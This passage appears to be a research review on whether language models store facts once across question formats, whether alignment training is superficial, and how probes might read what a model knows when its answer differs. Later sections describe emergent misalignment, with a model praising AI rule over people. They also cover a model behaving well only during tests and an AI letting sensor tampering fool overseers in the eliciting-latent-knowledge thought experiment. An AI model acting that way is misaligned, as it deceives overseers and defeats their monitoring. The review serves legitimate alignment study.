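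The direction of the failures fits fairly well with each fact being stored once. Some formats require the model to produce the answer (*generation*), while others require it to pick or check one (*discrimination*). Excluding true/false checks, facts that the model could already produce appeared on time in another format 40–90% of the time, compared with 3–42% for facts that it could only pick out. Recognising Paris in a list takes less knowledge than naming it, so a single weakly stored fact could produce this pattern.

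### Deleting the parts that serve one format

The second half of the study looked inside the finished model. For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a *mask*, a list that marks every attention head and feed-forward neuron as kept or removed. Training minimised a loss with four terms:

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + 10 L(sparsity)

- The necessity term rewards a mask if switching off the marked parts pushes the right answer down to chance. Chance is zero when the model has to produce the answer, 0.25 with four options and 0.5 with two.
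- For sufficiency, the researchers replaced "France" with meaningless letters, then patched in the marked parts' activity from the intact question. The right answer should come back.
- The specificity term penalises a mask if either operation affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
- The sparsity term keeps the number of marked parts small.

They used only facts that the model retrieved reliably in every format, and tested the masks on wordings and other facts not used in training. For each fact, the masks for different formats couldn't overlap, because any part included in one mask was excluded from later ones.

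For official languages in OLMo-2 7B, switching off the marked parts lowered accuracy on the target fact and format by 29–89% and changed no other measurement by more than 8%. Restoring the parts brought back 69–102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was hidden. OLMo-2 13B and Gemma-2 9B showed the same pattern. So did Gemma-2 27B on the two relations tested, with target accuracy falling by 10–93% and other accuracies changing by at most 2%. The drops were usually smallest when the model had to choose the wrong one of two options, a task it would still get right half the time if it had lost the fact completely.

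The masks for generation formats were cleaner than those for discrimination formats. Elhelo and colleagues gave each mask an *entanglement* score, the average of how much of the target's accuracy survived, how much other facts changed, and how much other formats changed. A perfectly clean removal scores zero. The mean was 0.11 for generation and 0.21 for discrimination. True/false checks scored 0.25, while ordinary multiple choice, at 0.15, was closer to generation. A high score may mean only that the search failed to suppress its target, but one would expect such failures if those formats rely on parts that other formats also use.

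Finally, the researchers let the model reason step by step before answering. They report results for landmarks in Gemma-2 9B in most detail:

| Parts removed | Accuracy lost, direct answers | Accuracy lost, step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| The tested format's own | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Another format's (the most damaging one for each fact) | at most 8% | 11–31% |

They conclude that reasoning draws on the parts for several formats. This is plausible, since a model that writes "this landmark is in Egypt" has in effect answered in a different format and can then copy the answer from its own text. But how the masks were trained could also explain both rows. The necessity term maximised damage to direct answers, so somewhat less damage to step-by-step answers is expected. The specificity term protected direct answers in other formats, but nothing protected step-by-step ones. Training masks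 on step-by-step answers would show which explanation is right.

### Separable parts can coexist with a shared store

Elhelo and colleagues argue that their masks rule out one store with a separate readout for each format. Removing the store should damage a fact in every format, and removing a readout should damage every fact in its format. The masks did neither. But a model may combine a shared store with smaller parts that help with one fact in one format, as in this invented example:

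| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Paris from a shared part | 4 | 4 |
| Support from a part for open questions | 2 | 0 |
| Support from a part for multiple choice | 0 | 2 |
| Total support for Paris | 6 | 6 |
| Support for the best wrong answer | 5 | 5 |

Removing the open-question part reduces the support for Paris to 4, so the model gets the open question wrong and the multiple-choice question right. Removing the multiple-choice part does the reverse. Each part is necessary for its own format and specific to it, and the two don't overlap. They can also pass the sufficiency test. Without the country's name, the wrong answer loses support too, and if its support falls to 1, restoring either small part is enough for Paris to win in that part's format. Yet two-thirds of the support for Paris comes from the shared part, which the search would leave out because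 removing it damages both formats and the specificity term penalises that.

Tests on new wordings and facts show that the masks didn't merely exploit quirks of the training prompts. Elhelo and colleagues also retrained the masks without the rule against overlap. Two masks for the same fact then shared on average 5% of the neurons that appeared in either, compared with 0.4% for random neurons from the same layers. They interpret this as a very small shared core. However, the retraining kept the specificity term, which discourages sharing even when overlap is allowed. An overlap 12 times as large as chance despite that penalty hints, if anything, that the formats do share something.

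A model may also have several interchangeable routes to a fact, in which case a search could assign a different route to each format simply because the loss favors different ones. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't counted the routes, and suggest repeating the search within one format after excluding the parts already found. If that search found a second set of parts for open questions alone, separate sets for open questions and multiple choice would be much less surprising. One could also train a mask to damage recall of France's capital in every format while sparing other capitals. Success would be direct evidence of a shared store, whereas every mask in the study aimed to confine the damage to one format.

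The study rules out the strictest version of the knowledge base idea, in which the question format does not affect how the model retrieves an individual fact. It does not establish how much of the fact the formats share.

### Where an edit works is not where the fact is

Using masks to find where a model stores a fact also assumes that an intervention that works must be acting where the fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this assumption for truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes had identified the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads with a standard direction made the model's answers more truthful, while steering random heads usually did very little.

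Editing the 16 chosen heads originally worked better than editing random heads because the standard direction was weak, so the difference is not good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were equally effective, although none of the five had high probe accuracy.

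Elhelo and colleagues instead fixed the edit, which was to switch parts of the model off, and searched for where to apply it. Switching a part off is much more limited than a trained edit, which can add new information. But their search could choose among all of a model's heads and neurons, so the same caution applies to its success.

For individual facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared causal tracing, which restores states in a corrupted run, with ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues based on tracing. ROME slightly changes one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, and the correlation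 was near zero at most other layers.

The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. There wasn't much variation left to explain, because ROME was at least 96% successful at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried weaker editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2%.

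They suggest that a fact may be present in some layers while many others could hold it, so that an edit at another layer overrides what the model has accumulated. Tracing would then correctly identify where the fact is in the hidden states during a run, but not necessarily where changing the weights would work. Similarly, if an edit at one layer changes the answer in every question format, that does not show that the fact is stored only once, because the edit may have overridden several stores.

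### Whether edits and deletions reach other formats

Edits often fail to change the model's answer even to other wordings of the same question. Shi and colleagues tested three editing methods on Llama 2 7B. After edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer to 99.9% of the original prompts but only 67.4% of the rewordings. The rates were 76.1% and 54.2% for MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, and 96.7% and 80.7% for SAKE, which steers hidden states. When they trained the editing procedure to favour stable hidden states, ROME's success on rewordings rose to 75.8%.

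Other methods do better. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes vectors that the model looks up by short word sequences at the end of the subject's name, and takes those sequences from the original wording and four generated alternatives. After 5,000 edits, 91% of the facts had vectors that no other edit had changed, and for those facts the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of rewordings. The subject's name changes little when the question is reworded, so an edit attached to the name should carry over.

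Success on reworded questions doesn't prove that the fact has changed, though. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions. If an edit makes "English" the answer to a question, "English" should be wrong when the question contains "not". The models still gave that answer almost as often as they did without the "not". The edits had apparently linked a word to a subject, and that link would carry over to any format in which the word is the answer.

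A true/false check is a harder test because the model must judge the new fact. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model that has learned an update through further training can produce the new answer instead of the old one, yet accept both as correct when asked to verify them.

*Unlearning* means trying to remove knowledge from a model, usually because it is private or dangerous. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, had models forget 200 famous people, then asked about them in four formats. In one format, the model had to spell its answer character by character, and so use different tokens. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell in Llama 3 8B, first for facts it should forget and then for facts it should keep.

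| Method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% / 48% | 34% / 29% | 6% / 5% | 19% / 14% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% / 8% | 49% / 21% | 20% / 8% | 15% / 4% |
| Concept redirection | 71% / 3% | 60% / 8% | 25% / 3% | 29% / 2% |

Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the person it is meant to forget. It worked best on open questions, the format used in training, and hardly at all on multiple choice. The model also lost nearly as much on open questions about people it was supposed to remember, so it seems to have learned to refuse open questions in general. A refusal tied to one format leaves the fact intact for the others, so one would expect this gap between formats even if they share a store.

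Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to generate texts about the person. It lowered performance on open questions by 42%, but by only 15% when the model had to spell out the same answers. Ye and colleagues infer that the training suppressed particular tokens more than the knowledge behind them. The percentages for multiple choice somewhat understate the forgetting, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. If the questions had four options, a fall to chance would be 65%, and rejection tuning caused less than a tenth of that fall.

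Concept redirection, which Ye and colleagues developed, makes a small change to one feed-forward layer so that the hidden state at "Stephen King" resembles the one at "Donald Trump". The model then answers as if the question were about Trump. In Llama, redirection had the largest effect in every format and did little damage to other facts. A single change at the name affected all four formats, so they must share at least the step of recognising who the question is about. This fits the standard account of recall, in which the model gathers facts at the subject's name. But redirection replaces King entirely, so it can't show whether his year of birth is stored in one place or several.

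The formats that resist unlearning vary between studies. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), forgetting was stronger on true/false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, and it dropped sharply for new phrasings. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that training on questions and answers removed more than training on plain sentences when the test also used questions and answers. Whether the training and test formats match may matter more than any fixed order of difficulty among formats.

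### How training text affects access

The studies of finished models can't control how a fact appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled this by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama-style models from scratch on biographies of all these people, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of them. They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

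Models trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, memorised the text but answered almost none of the test questions. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy rose greatly when each person had several biographies in different wordings, or when the sentence order varied.

Probes suggested why. When the training text varied, a person's attributes could be read almost linearly from the hidden states at the name. When each person had one fixed biography, the information also depended on the other words in the text. For example, the biography of an invented person, Anya Briar Forger, gives her birth date just before her birth city, Princeton. A model that always sees the two in that order can use the date to help predict the city, so it never has to connect Princeton with her name alone. When the biographies vary, her name is the only reliable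 clue to the city, and it is also the only clue that a question contains.

When some people had many biographies, accuracy improved even for people with only one. Mixing questions and answers into the original training also helped. Models trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who had appeared only in a single biography. They had evidently learned a way of storing or retrieving facts that applied to people who weren't in the training questions.

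*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) isolates this effect by giving two models identical training on the same facts about capitals. Only one had earlier practice with requests for information. Both could complete the statements they had learned, with accuracies of 0.987 and 0.998. When the request took the form of a list, the model without practice scored 0.000 and the other scored 0.977. Neither had seen lists during the experiment, so the second model can't have learned a separate copy of each capital from them. The first model's score of zero doesn't mean the facts were missing from its weights, since it could complete the statements. If Elhelo and colleagues had tested that model only on lists, they would have counted every capital as unknown under their threshold.

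## Whether alignment training changes only form

Practice answering requests can give a model access to facts it has already stored. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* extends this idea to almost everything a model learns in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which of the formats learned in pretraining to use with users. By "alignment" they mean post-training in general, including training in how to write a recipe.

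*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that fits the hypothesis well. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produce the fact, but only Tülu's answer is in a form a user would want.

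Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mostly teaches format, a few examples should be enough. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from online communities and most of the rest written by hand, without reinforcement learning. People then compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

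That result is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because a little training could change content as well as format. Even a single ROME edit can change a fact the model has stored.

### From form to values

The hypothesis is also the starting point of an argument about values:

1. Post-training changes only the form of a model's answers.
2. A model gets its values from post-training.
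3. So its values are a matter of form.
4. So a model can lose its values as easily as it can change its style.

The word "form" has two meanings in this argument. The claim that post-training changes only form is plausible only if form includes everything except knowledge and capability. Whether a model agrees to write a dishonest job reference then counts as form, because the model is able to write it either way. In the comparison with style, form means the wording of an answer, such as its register or language, and a refusal to write the reference differs from the reference in more than wording.

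If form means wording throughout, the first two claims can't both be true, since values affect what a model agrees to do. If form means everything except knowledge and capability, the argument does establish that values are form, but only in the sense that they aren't knowledge or capability. It doesn't follow that values are easy to remove, and that claim would need measurements to support it.

### What more examples add

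The claim that post-training changes only form has problems even in the broad sense, because some abilities keep improving with more post-training. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

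P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it didn't do so after a few hundred examples, as one might expect if the training taught only a format.

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of a Llama 3 8B model on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. They also report that total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning mistakes than with formatting mistakes (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 for mathematics). That comparison is weaker evidence than the different rates of improvement, because it seems to rest on only four versions of the model.

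Raghavendra and colleagues also found a flaw in judging models by which answers are preferred, as *LIMA* did. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers using the LIMA study's own instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. Because this test favors an assistant's style so strongly, it can hardly show whether a model needed to learn more than that style.

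The evidence on new knowledge is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about them correctly. A copy trained to recall a relevant event before answering got 32%, although it had not yet been trained on the new events. Presumably it was better at using what it already knew or at guessing. The researchers also report that post-trained models were better at learning new facts and using them in multi-step questions. Further training can add facts to a model, so the hypothesis has to be about where most knowledge comes from in practice.

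### Training by reward on reasoning

Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong because reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Base models trained this way on mathematics learn to write long chains of reasoning, and their scores rise on other reasoning tests as well.

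Lambert's earlier Interconnects post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, also called the hypothesis wrong, but cited the same training as support for a related idea, that post-training mostly draws out behaviour that pretraining has already made possible. One research project had trained models on up to 14.3 million worked mathematics examples. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems surpassed its results, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the mathematics from scratch.

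A simple calculation shows why reward training depends on existing behaviour. Suppose a model uses a successful approach with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where training adjusts θ, and success earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is p, and its slope is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.000001 at p = 0.000001, where the model has almost nothing to learn from. Training can't reinforce an approach the model never tries, because that approach earns no reward.

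After pretraining, a model may be able to do every step of a solution and still have almost no chance of producing the whole. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. This improvement is more than a change of format, though whether to call it a new capability or a better use of old ones is partly a matter of definition.

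The amount of training matters too. DeepSeek R1, which popularised this method, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, single experimental runs could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert expects that the view that post-training only draws out existing abilities will remain correct only for lighter training.

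### The hypothesis in bits

Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with a measure of information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

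A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without using a pretrained model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic. If the program could use a pretrained model, it might need only a good prompt. On this reading, the hypothesis claims that many tasks that are complex on their own are simple for a program with access to a pretrained model.

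Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that supply a prompt, train the model on a few stored examples, or add a small set of trained weights. They used the model to compress the text. Text to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so wording that the model predicts with high probability takes almost no space.

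Some of the programs were tiny. Without help, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. For Olmo3 7B, a program of 3,992 bits raised the English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The prompt-based programs include 3,704 bits of fixed Python code, so if this was one of them, the compressed prompt added only 288 bits, or 36 bytes.

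They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues and to Lambert that the hypothesis does not imply a perfect score from a few examples. A high score can require little information even if a slightly higher one requires much more. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one image file, and their largest programs did little better.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis much weaker. It now requires only that many tasks have a short program that scores fairly high, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short or how high. Their results are also consistent with the objection. The best program tried for the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, solved 58.4% of the mathematics problems and needed about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. The post-trained version solved 82.8%. A better program for the pretrained model may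 exist.

Post-training also made the required programs much shorter. Before post-training, Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. Afterwards, programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making the model's existing abilities easier to access. They acknowledge that the models' post-training data included the training sets for these tasks, which could explain part of the drop.

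A short program can change the content of a model's answers, not just their form. "Subtract one from every answer" takes very few bits and makes all the mathematics wrong. Conversely, putting the same facts into a language the model has never seen would change only the form, but would require a whole vocabulary and grammar. If a short program can give a model a value, that shows the change needs little information, but not that the value is like a style.

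### What a new output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count a change as superficial if it can be made in the output matrix alone, however large the change is. Making the change there leaves all the layers that combine information from different words as they were after pretraining.

They took Llama 2 base models and trained a correction ΔW to the output matrix W, so that the scores for a final state h became

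(W + ΔW) h

The correction learned to make the base model's word probabilities at each position match those of the corresponding chat model, the version that Meta had already post-trained. Using the chat model's probabilities instead of new example answers was meant to keep out knowledge that the chat model didn't have.

| Model | Mathematics problems solved | True and informative on TruthfulQA | Harmful responses |
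|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B base, new output matrix | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B base, new output matrix | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output matrix reproduced all of the chat models' improvement on harmful requests, 58% of their improvement in mathematics and 78% of their improvement on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA share was 94% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one.

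In one mathematics example, the base model with the new output matrix set the problem out step by step, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The new matrix had given it the layout of a good solution but had not improved its arithmetic. The modified model also matched the chat model almost perfectly over about the first ten words of a response, and less well after that.

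That pattern may explain why safety alignment looks superficial. A refusal depends heavily on its first few words, and the base model can complete the sentence once it begins with "I cannot". But the output matrix can only choose those words based on the request's harmfulness if the final state contains information about it. The result therefore suggests that the model had already learned to represent harmfulness during pretraining. The correction linked that information to a refusal, much as a probe links a state to a label.

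The correction, ΔW, also wasn't small. It contains about 131 million numbers, since Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the 7B model's states have 4,096 dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained it on questions from the same four collections that supplied the test questions, so some of its success may be specific to them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3 7B and found that other programs were shorter and more accurate. They see no reason why superficial knowledge must be readable by a single linear layer.

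Part of the correction carried over from one model to another. Chen and colleagues fitted a version for the 7B model that takes only the highest word scores as input, and applied it to the 13B model. Truthfulness rose from 23% to 55%, the same gain as with the 13B model's own correction. A map from one set of word scores to another is unlikely to store many facts, so a good part of the gain on TruthfulQA probably comes from how the chat models answer, for example by avoiding a confident opening.

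### What changes inside the model

An output matrix can imitate a chat model's refusals even if the chat model produces them differently. To see what post-training changes, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the hidden states of base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They examined stored knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence.

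The experiment on knowledge used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". It copied one hidden state at a time from the true statement to the false one and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The states that affected the output were nearly the same in Llama's base and post-trained versions, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements.

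The maps behind these correlations are coarse because Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels. Even so, individual positions differed by as much as half the scale on two of the seven sets. Patching also shows where a fact affects a run, which isn't always where the weights store it.

They then copied states between the two versions. A base model's state nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but a post-trained state often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use. If it had changed only the final choice of words, copying should have worked equally well both ways.

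The direction that separates true from false statements hardly changed after post-training. A probe that Du and colleagues trained on the base model and tested on the post-trained Llama was always within four percentage points of the accuracy of a probe trained on the post-trained model itself. Steering the post-trained model with the base model's truth direction worked about as well as steering it with its own.

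Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones. The base model's direction had very little in common with those of the post-trained models. When they added the post-trained Llama's own direction to its states, the model refused every harmless request, but when they added the base model's direction instead, it refused only 8%.

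They conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models, but their results are more mixed. They also tested a version of Llama that another organisation had trained on example answers alone. The base model's direction made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, and the direction from that version produced 98% refusals in Meta's model. Two separate rounds of post-training on the same base model therefore produced directions that worked in the same way, which suggests that the base model's structure limits how refusal can develop.

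The comparison of confidence was inconclusive. Post-trained models often give different probabilities from base models, and Du and colleagues looked for the cause in *entropy neurons*, which make all of a model's predictions more or less certain without changing their order. The ten they identified in each model's last layer were largely the same before and after post-training, so the difference in confidence must have another cause.

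These results fit the hypothesis well for facts and for the distinction between true and false, but poorly for refusal. The refusal result is compatible with the output-matrix experiment. Chen and colleagues showed that changing the last step is enough to produce refusals in Llama 2, while Du and colleagues found that post-training had also altered earlier steps in Llama 3.1.

### Where a model's values come from

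The base Llama in Du and colleagues' study refused 21% of harmful requests before any post-training. If those refusals reflected concern about harm, post-training would not be the only source of a model's values. But the refusals don't show that the model cared about harm, because its pretraining text may have included replies from earlier assistants, and a refusal can be a copied phrase.

Only 13 of the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues used to fine-tune LIMA decline a harmful or offensive request. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It seems to have needed little training on what counts as harmful.

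Chen and colleagues got a very different result when they trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the same 1,000 examples. Harmful responses rose from 66% to 84% in the 7B model and from 80% to 82% in the 13B model. The two studies used different models and test prompts, so their results don't contradict each other. As the 7B model learned to answer like an assistant, it also gave harmful answers more often, which would be very unlikely if its values were part of the format.

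A better description may be that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training makes one of them the default. A base model is trained on text by both honest people and swindlers, and can continue either kind. It also learns what honesty requires in a given situation. On this view, a model learns about values mostly in pretraining and acquires its tendency to act on particular values mostly in post-training.

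*Persona Vectors* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Models were instructed to show a trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up, and then its opposite. Comparing the two kinds of response gave a direction for the trait, as it does for a style, and adding that direction to a model's states made the trait stronger. When further training changed a model's character, its states usually shifted along the matching direction.

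### Whether a value can change as easily as a style

Persona directions make values look much like styles, but values seem more like knowledge because acting on them requires more information than a single direction could contain. An honest answer about Kenya depends on what the model knows about Kenya, and declining to help with a fraud depends on recognising the fraud.

A style also involves both a switch and the knowledge it controls. A direction can switch a model into French, but its knowledge of French is spread over a large part of the weights, took a great deal of text to learn, and remains when the model switches to English. A model that seems to shed its values like a style may therefore have changed only the switch and kept everything it controls. The switch can also be reversed. After further training had raised harmful responses from 0% to 96% in a Llama 2 chat model, Chen and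 colleagues reduced them to 8% by attaching a correction extracted beforehand, which lowered the model's MMLU score by one percentage point.

The clearest evidence that a small change can affect many values at once comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. About 20% of the trained model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were misaligned, for example praising the idea of AI ruling over people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

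This breadth is typical of a style. A model trained to talk like a pirate about cooking would probably do so about history too, whereas an edit to one fact often fails to reach even a rewording of the same question. But the model must have learned from more than the wording of its training answers. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code for users who had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That training produced almost no misalignment, so the difference lay in what the code meant in context.

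Later work found that the change was compact inside the network. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a direction from one misaligned model to reduce bad behaviour in others trained on different data. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), traced much of the effect to a feature for a "toxic persona" and found that a few hundred harmless training examples could largely reverse the misalignment. These findings support the idea that the training selects a character the model could already represent. In this respect, at least, changing a model's values can take as little training as changing its style.

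Emergent misalignment also depends on format. Betley and colleagues' model misbehaved more often when asked to answer in a code-like template that resembled its training data. In a second experiment, they trained models to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations. Those models gave misaligned answers mainly when the question was laid out like the training prompts. A safety test that uses only ordinary conversation could therefore miss much of the misalignment.

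It is tempting to conclude that the model stores its bad values together with the format. But a higher rate in one format doesn't require that. Suppose the log odds of a misaligned answer are a simple sum, in which training on insecure code adds 4 and a code-like template adds 2. These numbers are invented:

| | Ordinary question | Code-like template |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −7 (0.1%) | −5 (0.7%) |
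| After training on insecure code | −3 (4.7%) | −1 (26.9%) |

The template raises the rate of misbehaviour by 0.6 percentage points in the original model and 22 in the trained one, although its effect on the log odds is the same in both. The original model would look safe in both formats, and the trained model's misbehaviour would appear to be tied to code, even though training and the template act independently.

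A crossed experiment could test whether a code-like template makes any misaligned model misbehave more often, or whether a model misbehaves more often in the format in which it learned to misbehave. Researchers could train one copy of a model on insecure code and another on harmful medical advice in ordinary prose, then ask both copies the same questions in prose and in the template. In the first case, both copies should misbehave more often with the template. In the second, the copy trained on code should misbehave more often with the template, and the copy trained on medical advice should misbehave more often in prose.

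## Reading what a model knows when its answer says something else

If a model misbehaves more in some formats than in others, an overseer would have to test it in many formats, and it might still behave well only during the tests. Reading its hidden states could help avoid these problems. If the model represents a fact separately from how it answers, a monitor could recover "Kenya is in Africa" even when the answer is false, flatters the user or is strangely worded.

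Detecting what a model knows when it answers otherwise requires more than separating content from form. If a model represents Kenya as being in Africa but answers "Asia", a monitor has to identify the content the model represents as true, regardless of the content it states or the form of its answer. A crossed design therefore needs a third factor, whether the answer is true, with every fact appearing in every form in both true and false answers.

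What a model believes is also harder to establish than what it says. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the conversation clearly establishes it, for example in a tool's output; the model asserts it once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise; or the model needed to learn it to do well in training. They call an assertion that the model believes to be false a *knowing falsehood*. The definition ignores intent and excludes misleading statements that the model believes to be true, but it includes true statements that the model mistakenly believes to be false.

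### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known statement of the problem, a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it. The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere to forecast that picture correctly.

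One remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the training data contain only easy cases, on which at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

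Let t(x) be the truth about situation x, and b(x) what a person would believe about it. People write the labels, so the training loss for a reporter R is

loss(R) = Σ ℓ(R(x), b(x))

where ℓ penalises wrong answers. If t(x) = b(x) in every training case, the two reporters have exactly the same loss, and more cases of the same kind can't tell them apart. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

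Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case. Their argument shows that this method doesn't guarantee a translator, not that a real network would become a human simulator. Training might still favour the translator, for instance if translating is simpler than simulating a person.

A probe trained to detect what is true may instead detect what the language model is about to say. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, the labels for "what is true" and "what the model will say" are identical, so the probe could learn either one.

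### Separate probes for knowing and for saying

One way to separate what a model knows from what it says is to collect cases where the two differ and train a probe for each. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) did this in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* with 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that had missing or contradictory information. They followed the two-probe design that Park and colleagues used for multiple choice. One variant asks how many licence plates have two different letters, then requires the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B gave a number despite the contradiction.

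The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalisation probe predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable, as judged by a larger Llama model that read the responses. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe leaned towards "unsolvable" and the verbalisation probe towards "solvable". The table shows five of the seven models.

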